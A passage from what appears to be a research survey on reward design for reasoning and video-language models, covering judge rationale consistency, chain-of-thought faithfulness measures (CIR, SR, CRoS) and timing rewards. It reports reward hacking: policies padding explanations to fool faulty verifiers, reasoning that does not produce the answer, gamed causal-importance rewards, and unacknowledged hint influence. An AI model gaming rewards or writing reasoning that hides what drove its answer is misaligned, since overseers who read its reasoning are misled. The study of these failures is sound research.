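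In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the experts. o3's reasons included that the other response broke the limit and never named the product, and they matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini's reasons, which included emojis and the better response's description of itself as under 100 characters, matched none of the four. Over the whole benchmark, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 judges was about 0.4.

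A low value doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because the judge may have found valid reasons that the experts left out. The metric also doesn't measure whether the listed reasons influenced the verdict, a question that arises for all written reasoning. It is more useful for tracking how one judge changes during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models as judges by GRPO, so the judge was the policy. When only the verdict earned reward, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Because there is a measurement from before training, the comparison shows that rewarding correct conclusions made the stated reasons worse.

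The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons matched the experts' points. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on the main set, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The 14-billion-parameter judge reached 79.1% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

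The better reasons also made the judge more useful for training other models. Policies trained with the new 30-billion-parameter judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, and those trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On a set of difficult general prompts, the difference was about 2 points, within the margin of error.

### Proof checkers and trained graders

In mathematics, developers can avoid much of this problem by rewarding proofs instead of answers, because Lean rejects a proof with an unjustified step even if the conclusion is correct. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean to reward individual tactics, the commands that carry out the steps of a proof. A reward for the whole proof treats every step of a failed attempt alike. The added reward can credit sound steps before the first error, and it treats everything after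 that error as invalid.

This settles validity for statements that someone has written in Lean, but most reasoning problems are written in ordinary language. One compromise is to have the policy write formal steps alongside its prose. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes one such method, PRoSFI, which gives a reward of 1.0 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with some steps unverified, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

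The discount for unverified steps may have less effect than it seems. If a group of four solutions has rewards 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the unverified solution with reward 0.3 is below the average and GRPO makes it less probable. But if no solution in the group is fully verified and the rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the unverified solution gets an advantage of +1.73. A fully verified solution in its place would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On hard problems, where verified solutions are rare, this reward would reinforce unverified derivations about as strongly as an answer checker does.

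Checking formal steps also leaves the surrounding prose unverified. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards submitted proofs, the final answer and the agreement between the two, but notes that these checks don't verify every reasoning step in natural language. If the policy answers that a conclusion can't be derived, there may be no proof to check, and the reward then depends on the stored label.

Trained graders are the more general solution because they can read proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used reinforcement learning on proofs scored 0, 0.5 or 1 to train a grader to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. The grader was rewarded for using the required format and for coming close to the annotated score. Neither reward depends on whether the listed faults are real, so a grader could learn to give the right score for invented reasons, as the judges trained only on verdicts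 did. To prevent this, the paper adds a second verifier that penalizes the grader for listing faults that don't exist.

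## Reasoning text that does not produce the answer

Even a valid derivation may have no influence on the answer. A model's answer can be fixed before it writes any reasoning, with the justification added afterward, and an answer checker will still give full reward if the answer is correct. People who read a model's chain of thought to learn how it reached an answer, or to notice misconduct, assume that the text helped produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in models before and after training that rewarded correct final answers.

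### Two measures of a chain of thought

The first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Suppose the policy has written *T* tokens of reasoning and then an answer *y*. The researchers keep only the first *k* tokens, make the policy answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives to *y*. They do this for every *k* and compare each result with *p*_T, the probability after the full text:

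CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of two probabilities from their midpoint. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose *T* = 4 and the probability of *y* is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 after one, two, three and four tokens. With natural logarithms, the divergences from the final value are 0.37, 0.37, 0.10 and 0, so CIR is 0.21. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, CIR is below 0.001, because the policy would have given almost the same answer without the text.

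A low CIR can also mean that the policy reached the answer early in the text and then kept writing. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of the tokens, CIR is about 0.04, even though that first tenth was essential. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in several families of reasoning models. The answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps did not change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

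The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests what an outside reader can get from the reasoning text. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then derives an answer from the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Take the task of rotating a matrix with rows 6 6 and 0 6 clockwise by 810 degrees. A response that copies the matrix, reduces 810 degrees to 90 and describes the rotation gives the outside model all it needs to find the rows 0 6 and 6 6, so SR is 1. One policy trained on final answers wrote only that the rotation equals one of 90 degrees, and that one can transpose the matrix and reverse the order of its rows. Without the question there is no matrix to rotate, so a response like this would get 0. (The recipe also turns the matrix the wrong way, an error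 that SR isn't designed to detect.)

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient. A text can score 1 even if steps are missing, and a text that only repeats the question may also score 1 if the outside model can solve the problem without help.

### Forty tasks

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They did a separate training run for each task, with 20,000 examples per run, and a rule-based checker scored only the answer.

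CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that started with a high value tended to end with a high value (the rank correlation was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

On geometry problems, the policy learned to write out slopes, line equations and intersections. On a task that requires applying a series of operations to a matrix, however, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a restatement of the operations. The most extreme case comes from a repetition with Llama-3.2-3B. By the end of training on Futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the model's reasoning consisted of the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

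Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the policy could solve many of these tasks without written reasoning. They tested this by retraining it with the same settings but a prompt that made it answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the policy that answered directly was on average 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the reasoning policy was 18 points more accurate. This control supports the two measures without relying on truncation or an outside model. The result also fits the covariance rule, since the reward favors neither empty nor informative reasoning if both lead to right answers equally often.

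The task's difficulty for the model therefore matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one intermediate step in the reasoning of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, and had the model continue from there. Changes to wording carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases on school-level word problems, while changes to numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on harder multi-step arithmetic. The two figures differ in the kind of change as well as in difficulty, but difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation in the statistical analysis.

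Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a counterexample to their main result in hard mathematics. On the most difficult level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by only 45 points, so the 50-point threshold describes the 40 tasks but is not a general law.

The paper's example of improved reasoning from this run also shows that neither measure assesses whether the reasoning is valid. The problem asks for the area of the region between two V-shaped lines, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained policy describes the region as a triangle with corners that mostly lie outside it, multiplies a base of 6 by a height of 1.5, and halves the result to get 4.5. An outside reader could follow this text to the right answer, even though the derivation is wrong.

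### Worked examples and extra rewards

The researchers tried two repairs. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions to these tasks as if for a student, fine-tuned the policy on the reasoning without the final answers, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning.

Without any examples, CIR ended near 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Two or eight examples raised CIR to between 0.18 and 0.28 and SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. CIR was about 0.4 with either 64 or 512 examples, while SR was about 0.65 with 64 and 0.75 with 512. Accuracy levelled off near 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

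Several of these tasks had seemed not to need reasoning, but the policy became much more accurate once it had seen useful reasoning. The direct-answer control therefore showed only that the reasoning this policy wrote on its own didn't help.

The second repair adds one of the measures, CIR or SR, to the reward for correctness. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Because a policy could earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also scored the texts after removing paraphrases of the question. This stricter score rose too, which removed most of the concern about copying.

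A policy can raise its CIR reward by ending the text with an unpredictable answer, because CIR, unlike SR, doesn't remove the answer from the text. One policy trained with this reward was asked how many swaps would make a binary string alternate between 0 and 1. Its response fills two lists with unexplained numbers such as 992 and 210, then gives 557 as the answer. No reader could predict 557 from the first half of the text, so the text may well score high on causal importance.

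### Shuffling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object to rewards of this kind more generally. Cutting a text removes information and inserting an error adds false information, so either may change the answer even if the policy doesn't otherwise depend on its reasoning. Rewarding these changes also encourages fragile texts, because a policy can make its answer sensitive to cuts by leaving out useful content, and to inserted errors by not correcting mistakes.

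To test this, the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on puzzles about relations between people and puzzles that involve filling in a number grid. They compared the ordinary outcome reward with several added rewards. The "early answering" reward is higher the more often cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, and the "adding mistakes" reward is higher the more often inserting an error into the reasoning changes it.

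Both truncation rewards shortened the reasoning from an average of 1,890 tokens to about 350 or fewer. Gemini-2.5-Flash classified 52% of the steps as informative under the outcome reward, 41% under early answering and 31% under CIR. The reward for inserted errors lowered the share of texts with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", from 18% to 12%. On a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from given numbers, the share of steps containing a trial calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

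The researchers' own measure, Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs (CRoS), treats each line of reasoning as a step and shuffles the lines twice, each time into an order substantially different from the original. A frozen copy of the starting model then calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original text and after each shuffled version. The score is the value for the original minus the mean of the values for the two shuffled versions. If the original gives −0.1 and the shuffled versions give −0.5 and −0.7, the score is 0.5.

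Only correct answers receive this bonus, which depends on their rank within the GRPO group. It rises in even steps from -0.3 for the lowest-scoring correct answer to +0.3 for the highest. A correct answer therefore receives at least 0.7 for correctness and order together, while a wrong one receives 0.

The table compares the policies. The accuracy column covers five kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data. To measure acknowledgment, the researchers added a hint with a wrong answer to questions that the policy could solve. They then counted how often, when the policy changed its answer, its reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence. The last column is the rate of sycophancy over the same four types of hint.

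| Reward | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,331 | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Outcome only | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| + early answering | 350 | 34.2% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| + CIR | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| + adding mistakes | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| + SR | not reported | 43.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| + CRoS | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

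CRoS did best on accuracy and acknowledgment. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table, because each type of puzzle had only 100 questions. With 500 questions per type, accuracy was 44.9% with CRoS and 43.6% with the outcome reward. In a run with Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 58.4% and 56.4%.

The CRoS policy also had the highest sycophancy, and it refused fewer questions than the outcome-only policy on all three refusal tests. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a policy that relies more on its reasoning text also relies more on whatever enters that text, including a hint. If the sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the policy adopted the hint, multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how often it adopted the hint without saying so, which is about 14% for CRoS and 11% for the outcome reward. By this estimate, unacknowledged influence was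 more common under CRoS even though its reasoning contained more admissions.

The evidence against truncation rewards is mixed. In the main experiment, CIR lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on unseen puzzles but by only 2 points on the puzzles used in training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that accuracy held up, which is compatible with this result because they tested each policy on its own task. They also started from tasks where the reasoning had often shrunk to a sentence, leaving little for the reward to remove. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on the number grids alone, the CIR policy was more accurate on unseen puzzles than the outcome-only policy (43.4% compared with 39.2%).

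Their direct test of the measures is also open to question. They inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different places in the text. Across these places, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that CRoS is the most stable, but its scores are on a different, smaller scale, and relative to its lowest value it varied more than the adding-mistakes score did. Also, when the answer appears in the first line, the later steps are less necessary, so a measure of their importance should fall.

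CRoS measures how much reasoning depends on the order of its steps, but some good reasoning depends little on order. A proof that checks three separate cases is equally sound in any order, yet CRoS would rank it below an argument in which each line builds on the last. The score is also computed with the starting model, which may process the text differently from the policy as training proceeds.

### Reasons that a program can check

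All of these measures are indirect, because nobody has an independent record of why a language model gave an answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid this problem by having models explain decisions made by a program. The program is a list of access rules that allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the type of data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough to try them all.

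For any decision, the researchers can therefore compute every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed. Suppose the only rule blocks interns from sending credentials. When an intern tries to email a password, the minimal sufficient reason for the block is that the sender is an intern and the email contains credentials. The tool and the intern's past violations don't affect the decision.

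The exact reward is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), minus small penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. Precision *P* is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall *R* is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites the role and the credentials gets 1. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it gets 0.33.

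The prompt gives the model the rules, the situation and the program's decision, and asks it to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The experiment therefore tests whether the stated reasons are the ones that determined the program's decision. Unlike CIR, it doesn't test whether the reasons produced the model's own answer.

The researchers made seven faulty versions of the exact verifier and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every output without affecting training. Before training, the model's true reward on unseen rules was 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised this to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The cost in the table is the shortfall from 0.871.

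| Verifier | Fault | True reward after training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks only that the decision is named correctly | 0.714 | 0.16 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.667 and 0.639 | 0.20 and 0.23 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 | 0.18 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads at random which features are cited | 0.821 | 0.05 |
| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0.19 and 0.22 |
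| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.641 | 0.23 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844 and 0.806 | 0.03 and 0.07 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 | 0.00 and 0.03 |
| Judge | Claude Haiku decides which features are cited | 0.865 | 0.01 |

The policy exploited two of the seven verifiers, sufficiency and recall-only, by padding its explanations. Under the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score on unseen rules reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. One explanation from the end of training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The sufficiency verifier scored it 1.00 and the exact verifier scored it 0.55. The explanation was not unusually long, so a length check would have missed the padding.

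SR also fails to detect surplus material in a chain of thought, because that material doesn't prevent an outside model from finding the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did not test whether their SR reward led to such padding.

The outcome-only verifier failed in another way, by giving almost every explanation full reward, since the prompt states the decision and almost every explanation repeated it correctly. On 137 of the 150 steps, all the rewards in the group were equal, so the policy received no update. Random noise gave the policy nothing to exploit, but at 15% and above it left the policy worse than before training, and at 30% it did as much harm as the sufficiency verifier. The verifier with outdated rules scored the explanations far too low, but training succeeded because the verifier still ranked them in nearly the right order.

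Arunkumar and colleagues argue that developers can foresee much of this by testing a verifier on pairs of prepared explanations. The outcome-only verifier scored the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, with ties counted as half, and the sufficiency verifier did so 20.8% of the time. For the same amount of misranking that reached the updates, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

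Repetitions with other software and a second model confirmed the direction of these effects but not their size. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten repetitions, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The reduction was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The researchers ruled out three technical explanations for this difference in size but could not find the cause.

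An overall score can also hide the padding. On real access rules from public software, the padded explanations had a recall of 0.965 but a precision of 0.702. Their combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any model tested, although the differences between the models' combined scores were within the margin of error.

### Evidence on larger models

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and Yu, Chen and colleagues trained none larger than 12 billion. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to go from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one but ran out of memory. None of the three studies therefore shows what outcome rewards do to the reasoning of a large model. In the Qwen2.5 series, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low values on most tasks, while SR generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model.

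*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), an audit of 25 open models, gives similar evidence. When steps in the reasoning were edited, larger models followed the edited steps more, up to a limit. Base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 with at least 4 billion parameters differed by at most 0.03 on this measure, so post-training as a whole seems to have had little effect on reliance at those sizes. But all 25 models were small enough to run on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, and the task required step-by-step computation. According to the paper, reliance may fall if larger models learn to solve such problems without writing the steps.

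*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) covers the largest models trained for this purpose, with up to 235 billion parameters. It rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict how the policy would answer altered versions of the question. This raised a monitor's accuracy in detecting the influence of misleading cues by 35 points, but it raised predictability on general questions by only 2 points. The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one.

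## The order and timing of events

A model can answer correctly without using the evidence, just as it can answer correctly without relying on its written reasoning. A video-language model receives frames from a video and a question, and replies in text. If the question is multiple-choice, a model that followed the events and one that ignored the video earn the same reward whenever they pick the same option. With four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, so training favours using the video only to the extent that it raises accuracy above that rate.

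### Frames in order, shuffled and absent

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, measured how much this kind of training depends on the video. They used GRPO to train four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with 1,200 updates per run. The first training set consisted of questions from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated clips of simple objects colliding. The second consisted of puzzles made automatically from real videos, such as reordering shuffled groups of frames or deciding whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. The third alternated between the two. Three of the models completed training on all three sets, and Gemma-3-12B completed only the first.

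The main test used 105 CLEVRER questions about what would have happened if a scene had been different. Each model answered every question with up to eight frames in their true order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames. The table gives accuracy before and after training on collision questions alone.

| Model | In order | Shuffled | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1% → 41.9% | 40.0% → 42.9% | 17.1% → 27.6% |
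| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2% → 35.2% | 20.0% → 22.9% | 4.8% → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% → 63.8% | 67.6% → 66.7% | 16.2% → 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6% → 30.5% | 10.5% → 30.5% | 18.1% → 23.8% |

The 8B model gained 4.8 percentage points with ordered frames (95% interval −5.6 to 15.1), or 5 more correct answers, and 10.5 points with no video (0.9 to 20.6), or 11 more. The intervals overlap widely, so the test can't establish that the model improved more without video than with it. But the gain without video suggests that training changed the model's answers in ways unrelated to watching. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, distinguishing a gain of 4.8 points from zero would take nearly 500 questions. The intervals account only for the choice of test videos. Each model was trained once per recipe, and a second run might have given different results.

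The answer key may explain part of the gain without video. Of Sadhu and Cooper's original 300 test questions, 195 had two or three correct options, but the program that prepared the data kept only the last correct letter. As a result, D was the stored answer to 52% of the 300. The same program prepared the training questions, so a policy could probably earn extra reward by preferring D. On the 105 questions with a single correct option, always answering D would score 26.7%, close to the 8B model's 27.6%. The surviving records don't contain the letters the models chose, so nobody can check this explanation.

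Another part of the gains probably comes from learning to give a valid answer. Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-12B began well below the 25% expected from guessing, even with the video, which suggests that many of their responses contained no readable letter. In an extreme case, the 4B model trained on the frame puzzles scored 50.5% with ordered frames, 49.5% with shuffled frames and 0% with none. Guessing would not produce a score of zero, so this policy had apparently stopped answering without frames. Accuracy without video therefore depends on how often a policy guesses as well as on how many of its guesses happen to be correct.

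Only the 4B model trained on collision questions did clearly better on this test when the frames were in order. Its advantage over shuffled frames was 12.4 points (2.7 to 22.0), and before training it had been slightly negative. Sadhu and Cooper made 41 such comparisons across all models, recipes and test sets, and 38 of the intervals included zero. About two of the 41 would exclude zero by chance, so the three that did are weak evidence of an effect. All three came from the 4B model, one of them from before any training. However, the intervals were typically 10 points wide, so the other policies may have had small advantages that the tests missed.

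### Losses on real video

The results on real video are less ambiguous. After training on collision questions, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on 300 questions about the timing of events in web videos, and from 62.1% to 36.9% on 306 questions from MVBench, a broader benchmark. Both drops are far larger than the sampling error. On one MVBench task, which concerns the order of characters, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 11.8%, less than random choice among eight options would give. A loss of skill can't fully explain a score that low, so unreadable answers or a fixed preference for certain answer letters may have contributed.

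The same training raised the 4B model's accuracy on the two sets by 2.7 and 8.2 points, so rewarding answers about synthetic clips does not always cause the collapse. For the 8B model, mixing in the frame puzzles reduced the loss on the web videos to 2.7 points, and adding real-video questions with known answers reduced it to 1.0 point. Both changes also reduced the number of updates on collision questions, so it is unclear whether the variety or the smaller amount of synthetic data helped.

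Sadhu and Cooper then compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right answers. They used only questions with one correct option and trained Qwen3-VL-8B three times by each method. On new CLEVRER questions, the model scored 60.7% before training, 71.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 67.4% after GRPO. The 3.9-point difference between the methods had a 97.5% interval of 0.5 to 7.4, so it is better supported than the earlier 4.8-point gain. The advantage for ordered frames was also 2.8 points smaller after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

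On the real videos, GRPO scored 7.9 and 4.1 points below supervised fine-tuning, but about 10% and 5% of its answers were unreadable, compared with almost none after supervised fine-tuning. When Sadhu and Cooper counted only questions with readable answers, both differences fell below one point. The deficit was therefore largely a failure to state a readable answer, although the accuracy scores alone would have suggested poorer understanding of the videos.

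### Questions that depend on order

Shuffling the frames does not remove all information about time. A shuffled clip still shows which objects are present, and a dented car or an empty glass can reveal what came first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about two thirds of the collision questions correctly whether or not the frames were shuffled. Sadhu and Cooper suggest a reward that gives credit only when the order of events matters for the answer. This would require pairs of clips with similar content, where changing the order of events changes the right answer and both orders are physically plausible. They did not build such a set.

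Pairs like these are easier to write for text. Suppose a passage says that a company moved to Leeds in 2015 and to York in 2019, and the question is where it was based in 2017. A policy that compares the dates answers Leeds, but so does one that takes the shortcut of always picking the first city mentioned. If the passage mentions York first, the right answer is still Leeds, but the shortcut gives York. Swapping the years in the original passage makes York the right answer, while the shortcut still gives Leeds. A reward for answering all three versions correctly would remove the incentive for this shortcut, much as renaming the trains did in the puzzles of Helff and colleagues.

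Facts that change over time can cause an answer checker to give wrong verdicts. If the stored answer to "Who runs the company?" is two years old and the company has since changed its head, a policy that names the current head gets no reward, while one that names the predecessor gets full reward. Updating the reference would correct this, but it would not help when the reference is already right and the checker doesn't assess how the policy used the dates. Questions about durations have both problems, since a policy can reach the right number of days from the wrong pair of dates, and the reference may or may not count the first day.

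### Rewarding the position of an event

Developers can ask the policy when an event happens in a video, rather than asking for a multiple-choice letter, and score the interval it gives. As Cho, Jhoo and Kim explain in *Beyond Scalar IoU* (2026), the usual reward is the time shared by the predicted and true intervals divided by the time covered by at least one of them.

Suppose a video lasts 60 seconds and the event runs from second 20 to second 30. An answer of 24 to 34 shares 6 seconds with the event, and the two intervals together cover 14 seconds, so the reward is 6/14, or 0.43. An answer of 16 to 26 earns the same. Naming the whole video earns 10/60, or 0.17. Answers of 31 to 41 and 50 to 60 both earn zero, although the first misses the event by only a second.

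The model Time-R1 was trained with a version of this reward that also penalizes errors in the start and end times. It multiplies the overlap by one minus the start-time error as a fraction of the video's length, and then by the corresponding factor for the end time. For the answer of 24 to 34, both factors are 56/60, and the reward falls from 0.43 to 0.37. An answer that falls just outside the correct interval still earns zero because its overlap is zero.

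This reward measures timing directly and allows partial credit, which a letter answer doesn't. But it is still an outcome reward, so the reasoning that led to the interval doesn't affect it. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, found that Time-R1 performed about equally well whether they both trained and tested it with reasoning or did both without it. On Charades-STA, a set of home videos of indoor activities, only 8.3% of its reasoning texts mentioned a specific time.

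### Rewarding evidence about time

Zheng and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that depends on the frames around the event. They shuffle the frames near the true start and end of the event and calculate how probable the policy's reasoning text is with the original video and with the altered one. If *p* is the average log-probability per token with the original and *q* is the average with the altered video, the sensitivity is

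*d* = *p* − *q*.

"The person picks up a brush at 12 seconds" should become less probable when the frames around second 12 are out of order, while the probability of "the person seems to be doing something in the room" should hardly change. An answer gets a fixed bonus if its *d* is above its group's average and its interval overlaps the event by more than a set threshold. Reasoning that stays equally probable is not penalized directly, but missing the bonus lowers its advantage. Because *d* is compared with the group's average, some texts can earn the bonus even when none in the group depends much on the frames.

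With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reward raised the share of Charades-STA answers with an overlap above 0.5 from 61.1% to 63.1%. The full method, which first trains the model to imitate reasoning assembled from Gemini-3-Pro's timed descriptions of the video, reached 64.8%. With this imitation step but without the new reward, the score was 63.9%, so the reward added about one point on top of the step, compared with two on its own.

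After the full training, every reasoning text on Charades-STA included a specific time. When the researchers switched off the reasoning at test time, the score remained 64.8%. Scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9% and from 69.4% to 67.9%. Training with time-stamped reasoning may have taught the policy to locate events better, but the text it writes for a particular video contributes little to the answer. Zheng and colleagues also show a case in which the policy identifies the right times in its reasoning and then gives an interval that contradicts them.

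*Video-R2*, by Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), checks the timestamps in a model's reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro was given the right answer to each training question and wrote reference reasoning with timestamps. A language model then extracts the timed statements from the policy's reasoning and from the reference. A statement counts as supported if the reference contains a similar one at nearly the same time, and the reward is the share of the policy's statements that are supported. The full method gives this reward only if the reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the final answer, which the researchers call a consistency gate.

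The table gives averages over 11 video benchmarks for successive versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Consistency is the share of correct answers that match the conclusion of the model's reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 51.9% | not applicable |
| None, with reasoning | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.9% | 96.8% |
| + GRPO on answer and format | 52.3% | 76.8% |
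| + timestamp reward | 52.7% | 77.5% |
| + consistency gate | 53.0% | 81.6% |

Rewarding the answer and its format lowered consistency by 20 points, even though the policy had just learned to write reasoning that agreed with its answers. The timestamp reward recovered less than one of these points and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The consistency gate recovered another four points of consistency and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. The final policy was only 1.1 points more accurate than the original model answering directly.

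Maaz and colleagues report a larger improvement in how strongly the reasoning appears to rely on the video, from 61.5 to 69.9 out of 100, as scored by a language model. However, their separate averages for general and reasoning benchmarks imply a starting value of about 68, so the real gain was probably about 2 points. The score also measures only what the text claims to have seen. The timestamp reward measures the share of statements that are supported and ignores events that the policy leaves out. A policy could therefore earn the full reward with a single safe statement, whereas recall-only rewards encouraged padding in experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues. Maaz and colleagues chose this design because the reference reasoning is incomplete, which would make a penalty for omissions unreliable.

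Cho and colleagues keep the overlap reward but score the answers in a group jointly, giving more weight to the parts of the event that few answers cover. Suppose the event again runs from second 20 to second 30, three answers give 20 to 25, and a fourth gives 25 to 30. All four have an overlap of 0.5, so with the ordinary reward every advantage is zero. Under the joint rule, each second counts as 0.75 in the first half of the event and 1.25 in the second half. The first three answers now score 0.375 and the fourth scores 0.625. GRPO's normalisation turns this small lead into an advantage of +1.73 for the fourth answer, although it is no more accurate than the others.

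The weights become more unequal when the answers in the group disagree more, but they are never exactly equal as long as coverage differs. Averaged over Charades-STA and QVHighlights, a set of vlogs and news videos, this rule raised the share of answers with an overlap above 0.5 from 61.9% to 67.6%. Versions that weighted answers at a constant strength reached up to 65.4%, so more than half of the gain came without adjusting for disagreement.

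The joint rule also changed the reasoning, which it does not score. On Charades-STA, the reasoning averaged 78 tokens, down from 423 with the ordinary overlap reward. The first timestamp mentioned followed the event's position more closely, whereas the policy of Zheng and colleagues usually began with one near the start of the video. This comparison is somewhat unfair to their policy, because its preparatory training had taught it to describe events in chronological order. Its first timestamp would therefore be expected to fall near the start, even if it went on to locate the event correctly.

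The gains on long videos were small. On TACoS, a set of cooking videos, the joint rule scored 17.7%, and the method of Zheng and colleagues scored 17.3% when Cho and colleagues ran it. Zheng and colleagues had reported 36.5% for their method on the same benchmark with a model of the same name. Differences in evaluation can evidently affect scores far more than differences in reward, so only comparisons within one paper are informative here.

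### Generated video

Order and timing are harder to check when the policy produces the video itself. Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* that developers optimise most video generators for realism, attractive appearance and agreement with the prompt rather than for physical correctness. A judge can reward a clip for those qualities even when the events it shows could not happen.

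In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on a task with a definite solution. The policy was Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a generator with 5 billion parameters that had already learned from example clips. It received a picture of a maze and had to produce a clip of a ball moving from the start to the goal. One version of the training used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge of whether the clip solved the maze. Another used a program that tracked the ball and calculated

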